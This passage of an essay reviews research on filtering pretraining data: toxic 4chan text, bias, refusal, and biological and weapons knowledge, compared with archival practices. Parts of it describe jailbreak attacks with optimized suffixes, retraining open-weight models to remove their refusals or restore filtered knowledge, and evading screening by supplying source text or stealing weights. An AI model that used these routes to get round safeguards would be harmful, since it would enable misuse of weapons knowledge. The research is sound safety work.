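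Longpre and colleagues advised developers to prioritize a model's ability to detect toxic text during pretraining and to curb its toxic output afterward. They cited other researchers' evidence that toxic output could be curbed after pretraining, but did not test this on their own models.

### Adding 4chan to clean text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding toxic text instead of removing it. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of C4 plus posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for its abuse. The share of 4chan rose from 0 to 25 percent in steps of five points, and the total rose from about 20 to 26 billion tokens, so no model lost clean text as toxic text was added. They trained each version twice.

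They expected a benefit for a geometric reason. A model turns a text into a long list of numbers, which we can picture as a point in a space with many dimensions. A property such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in that space. Models have more properties to represent than they have dimensions, so some of the directions must lie close together. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a feature as the largest absolute cosine between its direction and the direction of any other feature:

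E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)|, taken over every other feature j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. An entanglement of 0 means that the feature is at right angles to all the others. At 1, some other feature lies along the same line.

An imaginary model has two dimensions and three features: toxicity, medicine and football. Medicine points at 30 degrees and football at 90. The model has seen little toxic text, and its toxicity direction points at 0 degrees, close to medicine. The cosine between toxicity and medicine is 0.87 and the cosine between toxicity and football is 0, so the entanglement of toxicity is 0.87. Pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also pushes it 8.7 units away from medicine, and its medical answers may get worse.

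Now suppose that more toxic training text moves the toxicity direction to −30 degrees. It is then 60 degrees from medicine and 120 from football, with cosines of 0.5 and −0.5. Its entanglement falls to 0.5, and the same push moves the model only 5 units away from medicine, but now also 5 units toward football. The definition uses the absolute value so that side effects in either direction count.

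Li and colleagues first trained a toy model with 12 features and four dimensions, so at least one pair of features must have an absolute cosine of about 0.43 or more. They made some features rare in the training data, and these were more entangled than the rest. The difference shrank as they added more examples of the rare features.

Li and colleagues used an indirect measure for the Olmo models because nobody can list all the features of a real language model. They fitted a simple linear classifier, called a probe, to the activity of each of the model's 384 attention heads, which are components that combine information from different words. If a probe can tell toxic text from harmless text, that head represents the difference in a form that is easy to use. Probes on the model trained with 25 percent 4chan data were about one percentage point more accurate on average than probes on the model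 trained with none. This gain was small, but more heads had highly accurate probes, and the researchers needed only the best heads for their next step. The models also got better at answering whether a text was toxic as the share of 4chan data rose, while their general knowledge scores barely changed.

The researchers listed the 50 vocabulary tokens closest to each model's toxicity direction, and counted about 6 toxic ones for the clean model and 11 for the model whose training data included 4chan. Both lists also contain ordinary names for groups of people, such as "Gay" in the first and "Jews" in the second, so the direction may partly reflect who a text is about. This possibility should worry anyone who cares about testimony, because pushing a model away from toxicity could then also push it away from mentioning those groups, much as the filters in the previous section removed mentions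 of them.

### What happened after treatment

The researchers tried several ways to make the finished models less toxic. The simplest was to prompt them for respectful text. Another was steering, which shifted the activity of the 30 best heads away from the toxic direction each time the model produced a token. They also tried two common kinds of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to copy example answers, while preference training trains it to favor the better answer in each pair.

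The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 percent 4chan. Perspective scores the toxicity of each model's continuations from 0 to 100. The prompts come from Toxigen and from RealToxicityPrompts, a set designed to draw out toxic replies. The loss is measured on ordinary web text, so a higher figure means the treatment did more damage to the model's general ability.

| Treatment | Toxigen: clean | Toxigen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicity-Prompts: clean | RealToxicity-Prompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: clean | Loss: 10% 4chan |
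|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

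Without treatment, the model trained on 4chan was clearly worse. A developer who publishes a pretrained model's weights is releasing the untreated version, so the first row is the relevant one for them.

Every treatment reversed the order, making the 4chan model less toxic than the clean one, but the size of the gap varied widely. After supervised fine-tuning, the 4chan model was only about two points less toxic, which is weak evidence for a policy when there were only two training runs. After preference training, it was 11 points less toxic on one test and 17 on the other. This may be because preference training includes worse answers as well as better ones, while supervised fine-tuning supplies only answers to copy. A model that already represents the difference sharply could therefore learn more from each pair.

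The steering results look the most dramatic, but strong steering raised the 4chan model's loss far more than the clean model's. It is fairer to compare medium steering of the 4chan model (loss 2.85) with strong steering of the clean model (loss 2.88). In that comparison, the 4chan model is still much less toxic on Toxigen (8.2 against 19.8) but has no advantage on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). With light steering, the 4chan model is less toxic on both tests.

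Adding 4chan text to the training data lowered the toxicity of the steered models only up to a share of 10 percent. Above that, toxicity rose again, although it stayed below that of the clean model.

Li and colleagues also attacked the models with 200 harmful requests, each followed by a string of characters that a program had optimized to make the model comply. Without steering, about four in five attacks succeeded on each model. With strong steering, 46 percent succeeded on the clean model and 38.5 percent on the one trained on 4chan. The difference is only 15 requests and could be due to chance.

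A curator should be careful about applying these findings to a filter. Li and colleagues used a training mix that was ten percent 4chan, which is far more abuse than an unfiltered crawl would contain. Mendu and colleagues estimate that hateful and violent pages make up only 0.3 percent of C4, so even the "clean" model had seen some. The experiment by Li and colleagues shows that adding toxic text can produce a better model after treatment, but not that the fraction of a percent in an ordinary crawl is worth keeping.

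The geometry also doesn't show how much added abusive text would help bigger models, because they probably represent more features, and nobody knows how many. If the toy model had eight dimensions instead of four, the unavoidable overlap among its 12 features would fall from 0.43 to 0.21, and a rare feature would have more room. Larger models should therefore need less help from added abusive text if the number of features stayed the same.

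### Less bias in a very small model

A recent experiment seems to point the other way. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) trained very small models on 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old may have heard. The text included speech to children, children's books, subtitles and Wikipedia, yet two classifiers labeled 3.4 percent of its sentences toxic or hateful. The researchers trained a new model after removing all of those sentences, and another after removing the same number of harmless sentences instead.

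This control makes the study useful because any filter shrinks the corpus, and a smaller corpus alone might change a model's biases. Both models lost about the same amount of general ability, but dropping the toxic sentences reduced bias substantially more. Trhlik and colleagues therefore attribute the difference to the toxic text itself. Rewriting the toxic sentences with a larger model reduced bias surprisingly little.

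The researchers measured bias with pairs of sentences, one that fits a stereotype and one that contradicts it. A score of 50 means the model prefers each kind equally often. The test does not measure detection or refusal, and a model can prefer stereotypes without ever producing an insult. The models resemble BERT, which fills in missing words and does not hold conversations. The researchers repeated one of their other experiments with several random starting points to check that the result was stable, but do not report doing so for the toxic sentences. They offer such models as a way to find, with little compute, ideas that deserve a larger trial.

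The findings of Trhlik and colleagues conflict less with those of Li and colleagues than they seem to, because both groups found that toxic text made matters worse before any treatment. Trhlik and colleagues compared the models trained with and without toxic text only at that stage, and the dispute is about what happens after treatment. They could settle part of it by taking the bias-reducing treatments they applied to their ordinary models and applying them to the model trained without toxic sentences. If the ordinary model still ended up more biased, a curator would have to choose between less bias and easier control of abuse. If it ended up less biased, the argument for keeping toxic text would extend to stereotypes.

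### Three things that "understanding harm" can mean

People who defend keeping toxic text in training data often argue that a model has to understand harm to avoid it. "Understand" can refer to at least three abilities. A model shown the abusive forum thread from the earlier example might label it as abuse, explain why it is abusive, or decline to write the next insult.

The ability to detect toxic text doesn't by itself stop a model from producing it. A skilled propagandist can spot hateful language as well as any moderator. The untreated model trained on data that was 10 percent 4chan detected toxic text better than the clean model did, but it also produced more of it.

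An assistant has to avoid drifting into abuse when it continues someone's text, and it also has to refuse direct harmful requests, such as one for a threatening letter. Longpre and colleagues and Li and colleagues mostly measured the first behaviour. Preference training can improve it while weakening refusal. Li and colleagues reduced toxicity by training on UltraFeedback, a public set of preferred and rejected answers. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, used the same set on another model of about a billion parameters, and its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 32 percentage points. Both results are possible because a model can comply with a harmful request in polite language, for example by writing a fraudulent email.

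### Refusing harmful requests

Maini and colleagues tested refusal more directly than Li and colleagues. They used other models to score web pages for safety, from 0 (harmless) to 5, and trained models with 1.7 billion parameters. After pretraining, each model received ordinary safety training and then training on mathematics problems, which tends to weaken refusals even though the problems are harmless. A model pretrained on the full range of pages then complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 43.8 percent for one pretrained only on pages that scored 0.

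Removing the harmful pages made the model somewhat worse at refusing harmful requests. When Maini and colleagues added rewritten versions of harmful pages, dialogues that refuse harmful requests, and moral lessons, compliance fell to 20 percent. They concluded that the model had begun to internalize principles. Their evidence does not establish this, because they measured how often models complied but did not examine why. A model trained on thousands of refusals may have learned to refuse without internalizing any principles.

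In a follow-up by some of the same researchers, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, at least 20 times as much text as Li and colleagues used. For some models, the training data included the rewritten harmful material and the refusals from the start. Others were trained only on safe text for the first 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, and one was trained only on safe text throughout. Before any post-training, the model trained only on safe text was the most likely to continue a harmful prompt.

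This result is weaker support for keeping toxic text than it first appears, because the safe-only model missed both the rewritten material and the refusals, and either absence could explain its behavior. Sam and colleagues reply that larger amounts of the special text did not consistently produce safer models. Under ordinary sampling, the safest models were those that started on it after 20 or 60 percent of pretraining, even though the model that had it from the beginning trained on the most of it. This is a fair answer to the claim that quantity explains everything, but it does not separate the effect of training on material about harm from the effect of training on refusals, since every model except the safe-only one got both.

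Sam and colleagues also fitted probes to their models, as Li and colleagues had. The earlier the special text appeared in training, the more cleanly a probe could separate safe from unsafe pages, though the differences were slight unless the text also carried warning tags. But the models with the cleanest separation did not behave best under ordinary sampling. Because a model can represent a distinction clearly without acting on it, a developer who measures only how well probes separate the pages could pick the wrong corpus.

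Lu and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of the text's content. They trained six copies of one partly trained model on a final 500 million tokens each, about 1 percent of the amount used to train the model until then. One copy received ordinary web text, another received harmful scenarios with unsafe draft replies and critiques of those drafts, and a third received prose about how models ought to behave. The other three received differently filtered web text, mathematics and synthetic lessons, respectively. After the same fine-tuning, all six refused harmful requests about equally often.

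During preference training, refusal fell by 32 points in the copy of the model that had finished on web text and by 24 points in the copy that had finished on harmful scenarios. Writing about good conduct gave little or no protection against this drop. An archivist who defends keeping hateful records would expect examples of harm, with criticism attached, to protect better than statements of principle.

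The protection appeared only when the harmful scenarios came last in training, and it almost vanished when the 500 million tokens were a tiny fraction of a much longer pretraining run. Developers of large models would therefore need far more such text, placed near the end. Lu and colleagues also didn't train a copy of the model on the harmful scenarios without the critiques, so the critiques alone may account for the protection.

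These experiments make it doubtful that removing toxic text is a good way to make a model refuse, even though removing medical tokens helped Rathi and Radford's model refuse health questions. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports much better results from filtering biological text, and suggests that harmful tendencies respond to filtering differently from knowledge.

### Explaining why text is harmful

None of the experiments that varied the amount of toxic text tested whether the models could explain anything. This gap is awkward because explanation is the ability that matters most in the archival argument. A teacher who shows a class the Duluth postcard wants the students to explain what was wrong with selling it, not just classify pictures as harmful or harmless.

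Researchers who study finished models have begun to score the abilities separately. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) rates models on producing harmful answers, on detecting harmful requests with a yes or no, and on explaining the harm, with another model grading each explanation from 1 to 5. In one test, after the researchers removed parts of Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct to stop it from refusing, some of its explanations became absurd. For example, it said that a request for a message encouraging suicide was harmful because of a typing error and unclear definitions. A model can thus call a request harmful but give a reason unrelated to the harm, and a yes-or-no test would not reveal this.

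*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) adds a reason to expect filtering to affect moral judgment and refusal differently. In four open models from three families, the internal patterns used for moral judgment developed during pretraining, and post-training adjusted them without rebuilding them. Refusal developed mostly in post-training. About three-quarters of what drove it lay outside the patterns used for moral judgment, although the models varied, and Llama's refusals drew on broader moral content than those of the other models.

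If that holds generally, filtering the pretraining corpus is more likely to damage a model's ability to judge and explain harm than its ability to refuse, because post-training can add refusals later. A developer who tests a filtered model only for refusals would be testing the ability least likely to show the damage. This inference is indirect because the study didn't involve changing the pretraining text.

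### What a curator can decide now

The right amount of toxic text depends on what will happen to the model after pretraining. A team building a tool for moderators has good reason to keep it, and Longpre and colleagues' results even support removing some of the blandest text instead. A developer who will release a model without post-training has good reason to filter, because no later training will reduce the abuse and stereotypes in the model's output. The choice is harder for an ordinary commercial assistant, which goes through preference training. Li and colleagues' results support keeping some toxic text in that case, but the experiments that varied the amount of toxic text used models with at most 1.7 billion parameters.

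The experiments also provide little evidence about the records that archivists would argue for keeping. 4chan posts resemble the abusive thread, whereas the victim's essay and the page about the Duluth postcard contain or describe hatred and also show what it did to people. No one has compared detection, explanation and refusal across three models, one trained on raw abuse, one on the same amount of testimony and history about abuse, and one on harmless text.

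The experiment would take little compute. Each of Li and colleagues' training runs took less than 12 hours on 16 processors, so two runs for each of the three corpora would need under 1,200 processor-hours. If the model trained on testimony detected and explained abuse as well as the model trained on 4chan, and produced less abuse when untreated, a curator could remove most of the 4chan threads and keep the testimony. That result would also make the false removals described in the previous section more serious, because filters would be deleting text that teaches a model to recognize abuse.

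## Weighing the removal of dangerous technical knowledge

The technical paper about a disease-causing organism in the running example can do harm even if a model doesn't imitate it. A model has to imitate the abusive thread to repeat its abuse, but it could politely explain the paper's method to someone who wants to kill people.

### Why archives lock some records away

Archives usually close records with dangerous contents and seldom destroy them for that reason. A closed record is kept but withheld from readers, usually for a set period. In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 automatically declassifies most historically valuable government records after 25 years, but agencies may withhold information that would help someone develop, produce or use weapons of mass destruction. After 50 years, except in extraordinary cases, they may withhold only information that would reveal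 human intelligence sources or key design concepts of those weapons. Nuclear weapon designs also come under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which sets no date for their release.

Such long closures make sense for weapons, because a design that worked in 1955 still works, but they would make little sense for the Duluth postcard. An archivist can make a racist document safer to read by explaining who wrote it and whom it hurt, but a note warning that a weapon recipe is dangerous only confirms that it works. A false recipe is mostly harmless, whereas a racist pamphlet does harm even though its claims are false. A weapon can also kill people who never saw the document, so letting readers choose what to look at does not protect the victims. Archivists therefore have to ask who is reading and what the record would enable that person to do.

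Closing a record also works badly once it has been open. In late 2018 the UK's National Archives withdrew files on the early British nuclear program from its reading room so that the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority could review them. Historians had already used some of the files for years, and nobody could take back the notes they had made.

A developer can't easily restrict a single fact in a trained model to certain users, so the developer may remove text that an archive would keep in a restricted collection.

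### Removing biology papers from a large corpus

In *Deep Ignorance*, a joint project of EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tried to produce a model that knew ordinary biology but little that would help with biological weapons by filtering its training data. To measure weapons-related knowledge safely, they used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on facts that are harmless in themselves but related to dangerous work.

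The filter has two stages. First, a program searches each document for about 6,000 technical terms, which a model had extracted from 24,453 papers on sensitive biology. A document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the corpus. About 92 percent of documents passed this check and skipped the slower second stage, in which a small classifier scores the rest and removes those above a threshold. A health leaflet about coughs might mention pathogens often enough to reach the classifier, which should then score it below the threshold.

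The "strong" filter is the simpler of the two that the researchers compared. It uses no classifier and removes every document with two or more listed terms, which came to 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. The "weak" filter does the same for the first 500 billion tokens and uses the classifier only for the last 50 billion, which contain more scientific and other high-quality text. Running the classifier took about 0.83 percent as much computation as training a model. The researchers trained models of 6.9 billion parameters with each filter and with none, all on 550 billion tokens.

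Ordinary scores on WMDP-Bio would have been misleading, because always picking the longest answer gets 46 percent of the questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models scored at about chance on that version and worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice one.

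The researchers found no overall loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, though they noted in a post on EleutherAI's blog that the strong filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions. They were surprised that removing so much text did so little damage, and concluded that developers should worry more about removing too little than too much.

### How long the ignorance lasts

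This result is especially relevant to developers of open-weight models, because anyone can download such a model and train it further to remove its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on about 300 million tokens of the papers that the filter was meant to exclude. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. Safeguards that the researchers had added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Even further training on encyclopedia articles weakened those safeguards, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

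In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues estimate that the computing for one such attempt, using 300 million tokens, would cost less than $100. That attempt narrowed the gap without closing it, but anyone who can afford one attempt can probably afford several.

Good data may be harder for an attacker to get than computing power. The WMDP questions and their collections of papers, which also cover other subjects, cost over $200,000 to make, and a collection of truly dangerous documents would take rarer expertise. O'Brien and colleagues think getting the data could be the main obstacle, though they concede that nobody understands how the effort put into such a collection relates to what a model learns from it.

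Glarou and Jaggi found that a filter's protection wore off much sooner. At their largest scale, a filtered model matched the unfiltered model's error on medical text after training on only about 100,000 tokens of medical articles. Their models were smaller, but the difference in results is probably also partly due to what they measured. A model can get much better at predicting medical prose by picking up its style and vocabulary, whereas a WMDP-Bio question usually requires a particular fact. A developer who wants to know how long a filter's protection lasts should therefore test whether the model has learned the facts that were filtered out.

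### Information that the user supplies

Filtering training data limits what a model learns, but not what it can use from a prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that another model wrote from the abstracts of papers on sensitive biology. The filtered models scored little better than chance on their own, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding a safeguard that disrupts a model's processing of the subject prevented this, but no defense the researchers tried worked against someone who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

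Many models can now search the web, which seriously limits what removing text from their training data can achieve. O'Brien and colleagues reply in a footnote that a person who can find the text could read it without the model, so the model adds little. This is a good reply if the reader is a trained biologist, but a novice may find the right paper and understand almost none of it, and explaining difficult text is one of the things language models do best. Archivists face a similar problem when they close a file whose contents are already available in a library.

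### A third less, or a tenth less

Anthropic ran its own experiment on a wider range of weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained models from scratch on the remaining text. On WMDP questions, accuracy fell from 33.7 percent to 30.8 percent. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33 percent, which looks wrong until one allows for guessing. Each question has four options, so random guesses are right 25 percent of the time:

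share of the advantage that remains = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 0.67.

Out of 1,000 questions, a guesser would get about 250 right, the unfiltered model 337, and the filtered model 308. Filtering therefore cuts the model's lead over the guesser by a third, from 87 questions to 58, while total correct answers fall by less than a tenth. The one-third figure is the fairer measure because filtering can't remove the roughly 250 correct answers expected from luck.

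The estimated reduction is also imprecise, because the lead was small to begin with. Each accuracy has a margin of error of 0.4 points, and if both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true reduction could be as low as 25 percent or as high as 41 percent. Chen and colleagues also tried several thresholds and reported this result for one of them, which may make the filter look slightly more effective than it is. At that threshold, they found no significant drop in the model's performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge or ordinary science.

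*Deep Ignorance* reports a much bigger effect. The two experiments used different models and covered different weapons, so the exact difference is not very meaningful. But O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much, whereas a filter aimed narrowly at weapons leaves all the related science in the training data.

### The classifier that did well on the wrong test

Before filtering anything, Chen and colleagues compared six methods for recognizing weapons information. They had no labeled documents, so they generated them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A version trained without refusals answered WMDP questions to produce the harmful documents, and the ordinary version answered chemistry and biology exam questions to produce the harmless ones. They then scored the methods by F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

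Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written instructions, scored highest at 0.96. A much smaller model that the researchers had fine-tuned on labeled examples scored 0.94. Running Sonnet over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the small model scanned everything. In one version of the filter, Sonnet provided a second check, which was expected to keep harmless scientific text with little loss of safety. That version did worse than the small classifier alone. It did not reduce the model's weapons knowledge, and the WMDP score rose slightly.

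Chen and colleagues suggest two plausible reasons. The first is that real web pages differ from the synthetic documents. The second is that the line between harmful and harmless text may be too subtle to put into written instructions, while a fine-tuned model can learn it from examples. An answer to a weapons question is entirely about weapons, but a real page might contain one useful step in the middle of an article on crop disease. Any such page that Sonnet wrongly cleared went back into the corpus. A gap of 0.02 on an easy test is also a poor guide to which classifier will miss fewer harmful pages on a hard one.

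The failure is more striking because the test should have favored the right facts. The synthetic weapons documents answered WMDP questions, and the final evaluation also used WMDP questions.

The researchers did read samples of the pages their classifier flagged, and the samples matched what they wanted to remove. This checks the classifier's precision but can't reveal the harmful pages it missed. Bailey's habit of opening the files before trusting a theory about them would help here. A few hundred real pages from both sides of the threshold, labeled by people who know the subject, would make a better test than any number of synthetic ones.

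### Knowing a fact and having a tendency

Removing toxic text did little to make models refuse harmful requests, but removing biology papers worked well. O'Brien and colleagues propose that filtering is suited to removing knowledge but not propensities. A propensity, such as a readiness to insult people or go along with a harmful request, requires no precise information. A model trained without 4chan still learns the same words from other text and finds many examples of anger in novels. A technical fact is exact and appears in only a small share of documents, so a model trained without those documents has little information from which to reconstruct it.

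Rathi and Radford's models lost most of their medical knowledge when the researchers filtered medical tokens out of the training data. However, O'Brien and colleagues tested some of the models that Maini and colleagues had trained on text filtered for harmful content in general, and found that these did not consistently resist retraining better than unfiltered models.

The evidence on filtering is mixed. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews the research and finds that filtering gives lasting protection when it removes an entire field of science or engineering, but not when it targets a behavioral tendency or a niche scientific topic. It also cites a test in which filtering had no effect on gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and notes that developers often disclose too little for anyone to work out why.

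The failure on niche topics counts against the hypothesis, because niche topics consist of precise knowledge. The effect of filtering might depend instead on how much of the removed material a model can learn from the rest of the corpus. Ordinary text contains nearly everything a model needs to be rude, and general virology may contain most of what it needs to answer a narrow question about one virus. If a curator removes an entire field, the remaining text contains much less of what the model would need. If this is right, a curator who wants a strong effect has to remove a lot of harmless science along with the dangerous part, which would help explain why Anthropic's targeted filter had a modest effect.

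O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be wrong. They expected the models to know even less biology as a result, but the filtered models' scores often rose. The researchers suspect that the false papers made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the questions. WMDP-Bio scores may therefore partly reflect something other than precise knowledge.

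Two findings would count heavily against the hypothesis. The first would be that abuse came back no faster than biology after researchers filtered both out of the same corpus with equal recall, trained models of the same size, and retrained them by the same amount. The second would be that a large model worked out the excluded facts from the remaining text. Today's comparison rests on separate experiments that used different model sizes and filters. They also measured different things. The toxicity researchers mostly counted bad behavior, while O'Brien and colleagues counted correct answers to WMDP questions, which don't show whether a model is willing to help.

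### What happens as models grow

The best current models are far larger than any of these, so a curator needs to know whether filtering becomes more or less effective as models grow. Experiments published in 2026 suggest that, so far, it becomes more effective. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) mainly tested removable modules, but they also trained ordinary filtered models for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues worked with protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids instead of text.

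| Experiment | What the filter removed | Parameters | What happened as the models grew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 61 million to 1.8 billion | Filtered models fell further behind on medicine |
| Roland and colleagues | Cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language | 50 million to 5 billion | Filtered models fell further behind on these subjects and kept up on the rest |
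| Maiwald and colleagues | Proteins from viruses | 8 million to 3 billion | Filtered models fell further behind on viral proteins and kept up on others |

Roland and colleagues offer a likely reason. A small model improves on any subject mainly by learning how language works in general, which it can do from any text. A larger model has already learned that, so more of its improvement on nuclear physics comes from text about nuclear physics. The researchers trained only one model of each kind at two billion parameters and above, so that part of the curve is the least certain.

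Filtered models can fall further behind unfiltered ones as they get larger and still become more capable. Maiwald and colleagues tested how well their models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Between the smallest size and the largest, the unfiltered models' score rose by 0.196, while the filtered models' score rose by 0.071, or 36 percent as much. A developer who has to keep a model below some fixed level of danger therefore can't rely only on the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

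Most of the loss in that experiment also fell on a single family, the retroviruses, and for some families the filter made almost no difference to the predictions. Training on the excluded proteins restored nearly all of the lost ability for under $80 of computing, even for the largest model. This cost rose with model size, and the researchers think it could become an obstacle for much bigger models. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already warned that attackers may be able to recover what filtering removes from biological models.

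Text that the filter misses could reverse the trend. If 10,000 documents in a corpus explain a dangerous method and the filter catches 99 percent of them, 100 remain. A small model might learn nothing from those 100, but a larger one that learns from fewer examples could pick up the method. Rathi and Radford raise this possibility, and they found that adding even a small number of random errors to their classifier's labels made the filter noticeably weaker. Roland and colleagues left half of their training data unlabeled, so the filter let those documents through. The filtered model then did as well on the excluded subjects as the unfiltered model had done after 85 percent of its training.

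### The cost to science and to defenders

The exam scores in *Deep Ignorance* probably understate the loss caused by the strong filter. In the final stage of training, the word list flagged 9.36 percent of documents, while the weak filter, which also used the classifier, removed 4.96 percent. So the classifier cleared almost half of the documents the list flagged. O'Brien and colleagues searched more than 400 million documents, so the list alone removed over 30 million. If the classifier would have cleared a similar proportion of those, about 15 million were false removals by its standard.

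A model can lose all of the removed documents and still pass a college biology exam, because college biology is in thousands of textbooks and lecture notes. The loss would show up in harder work that MMLU doesn't test, such as choosing between two vaccine designs. Chen and colleagues noticed that when they filtered too aggressively, performance in chemistry and biology declined first.

The people who most need the missing knowledge are often those who protect others from its misuse, such as vaccine developers, hospital laboratory staff and the public-health officials who investigate outbreaks. Losing the same knowledge may hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders have to prepare for many methods and an attacker needs only one that works. Attackers and defenders share even more of the knowledge they need in computer security, where fixing a flaw requires understanding how someone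 could exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this as an open question for filtering.

Cheap retraining weakens both this objection and the safeguard. A vaccine laboratory with the right papers and some engineering skill can restore the missing knowledge to a filtered open-weight model. A district hospital probably can't, and would be left with a model that gives vague but confident answers about infections.

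### Whether closed models gain anything

A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also train the model to refuse, screen questions and answers, and ban users who abuse it. Critics can therefore argue that filtering the training data adds nothing. If the company's screening can catch the model explaining a dangerous method it has looked up, it should also catch the model explaining that method from memory. If it misses the looked-up explanation, filtering doesn't help either, because the model can search for what was removed.

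The argument is strong, but it assumes that screening either works or fails, when in practice it catches some attempts and misses others. A model that has to find and read a source before it answers gives a monitor more to detect. Rathi and Radford similarly argue that a model that lacks the knowledge has to reason at length, which gives a classifier more text to judge. Filtering the training data also still works if someone steals the model's parameters and runs it without the company's screening.

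These advantages may not justify making a company's only model worse at biology, especially if most of its scientific users are honest. The case for removal is much stronger for an open-weight release, because anyone can switch off the screening and the developer can't recall copies. A developer planning such a release has good reason to leave the invented paper out of the corpus, and to check first how many ordinary microbiology papers the same rule would exclude.

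## Choosing between removal, restriction, annotation and rewriting

A developer who leaves the invented paper out of a corpus treats it more harshly than most archives would. Archivists can handle a harmful record in several ways without destroying it, and researchers have developed rough training equivalents for most of them. These equivalents resemble the archival methods less closely than their names suggest, partly because an archivist who restricts or annotates a record can still return to the original.

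### What archives do short of destruction

The simplest measure is to close records for a fixed term. The US National Archives keeps each federal census closed for 72 years, so it opened the 1950 returns on April 1, 2022. Archivists can apply this rule without reading the forms. It suits records whose harm fades over time, as it does for most census answers.

Supervised access lets some people use restricted material earlier than others. The UK Data Archive at the University of Essex offers its most confidential datasets through SecureLab. Researchers complete training, get accreditation, and analyze the data on SecureLab's computers. They can't download the data, and staff check their results before releasing them.

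Redaction hides part of a record from everyone who receives a copy. The Stasi Records Archive in Berlin holds the files of the East German secret police. People who ask for their own file get a copy on which staff have blacked out personal details about other victims and bystanders. Informers don't get this protection, and the people they reported on can ask for the informers' real names.

Content warnings and contextual description keep records accessible and are meant to change how people read them. In 2021 the US National Archives put a notice about potentially harmful language at the top of every page of its online catalog, including the one for the Constitution, and had to explain that the notice did not refer to any particular record. A warning this general doesn't help a reader decide what to open. Description can be more specific. Library and Archives Canada has retitled photographs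 of Indigenous people where the old caption was offensive or left the sitter unnamed, but it keeps the earlier title in the catalogue entry, so historians can still find out what officials once called the people pictured.

### Labels attached to toxic text

The closest training equivalent of a content warning is a label next to the toxic text. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) split documents from The Pile into sentences and scored each one with a toxicity classifier. They put one marker before each sentence that scored as acceptable and a different marker before the rest. A model trained on this text learns what usually follows each marker. To get clean text, the user begins the prompt with the marker for acceptable sentences.

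Korbak and colleagues trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. The average toxicity score of the models' output fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with markers. Markers also balanced low toxicity and general ability better than filtering did. Adding them only in a later stage of training worked much less well. However, the researchers used the same classifier to label the training text and to grade the output, so the models may still have produced abuse that the classifier can't detect.

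*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (Prabhumoye, Patwary and colleagues, 2023) labels text for toxicity in plain English instead of with special markers. The researchers split documents into samples of 2,000 tokens and scored them with Perspective. They put a sentence such as "This is a toxic post" before most samples that scored 0.5 or more, and a matching non-toxic label before most that scored below 0.1. They then trained models of 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. With the non-toxic label in front of each prompt, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell by 61 percent, compared with 17 percent when the toxic samples were removed from the training data instead.

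Without the label in the prompt, the improvement fell by 54 points to about 7 percent, so a user who omitted the label would have been better off with the filtered model. The labels may also have been less accurate than the researchers thought. They believed Perspective could score about 4,000 tokens at a time, but if its 501-character limit already applied, many labels described only the opening of a sample.

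Unlike an archivist's warning on a record, a label in training data may make harmful text easier to imitate. The model learns what kind of text follows each label, "toxic" as well as "non-toxic", so anyone who controls the prompt can presumably ask for toxic text.

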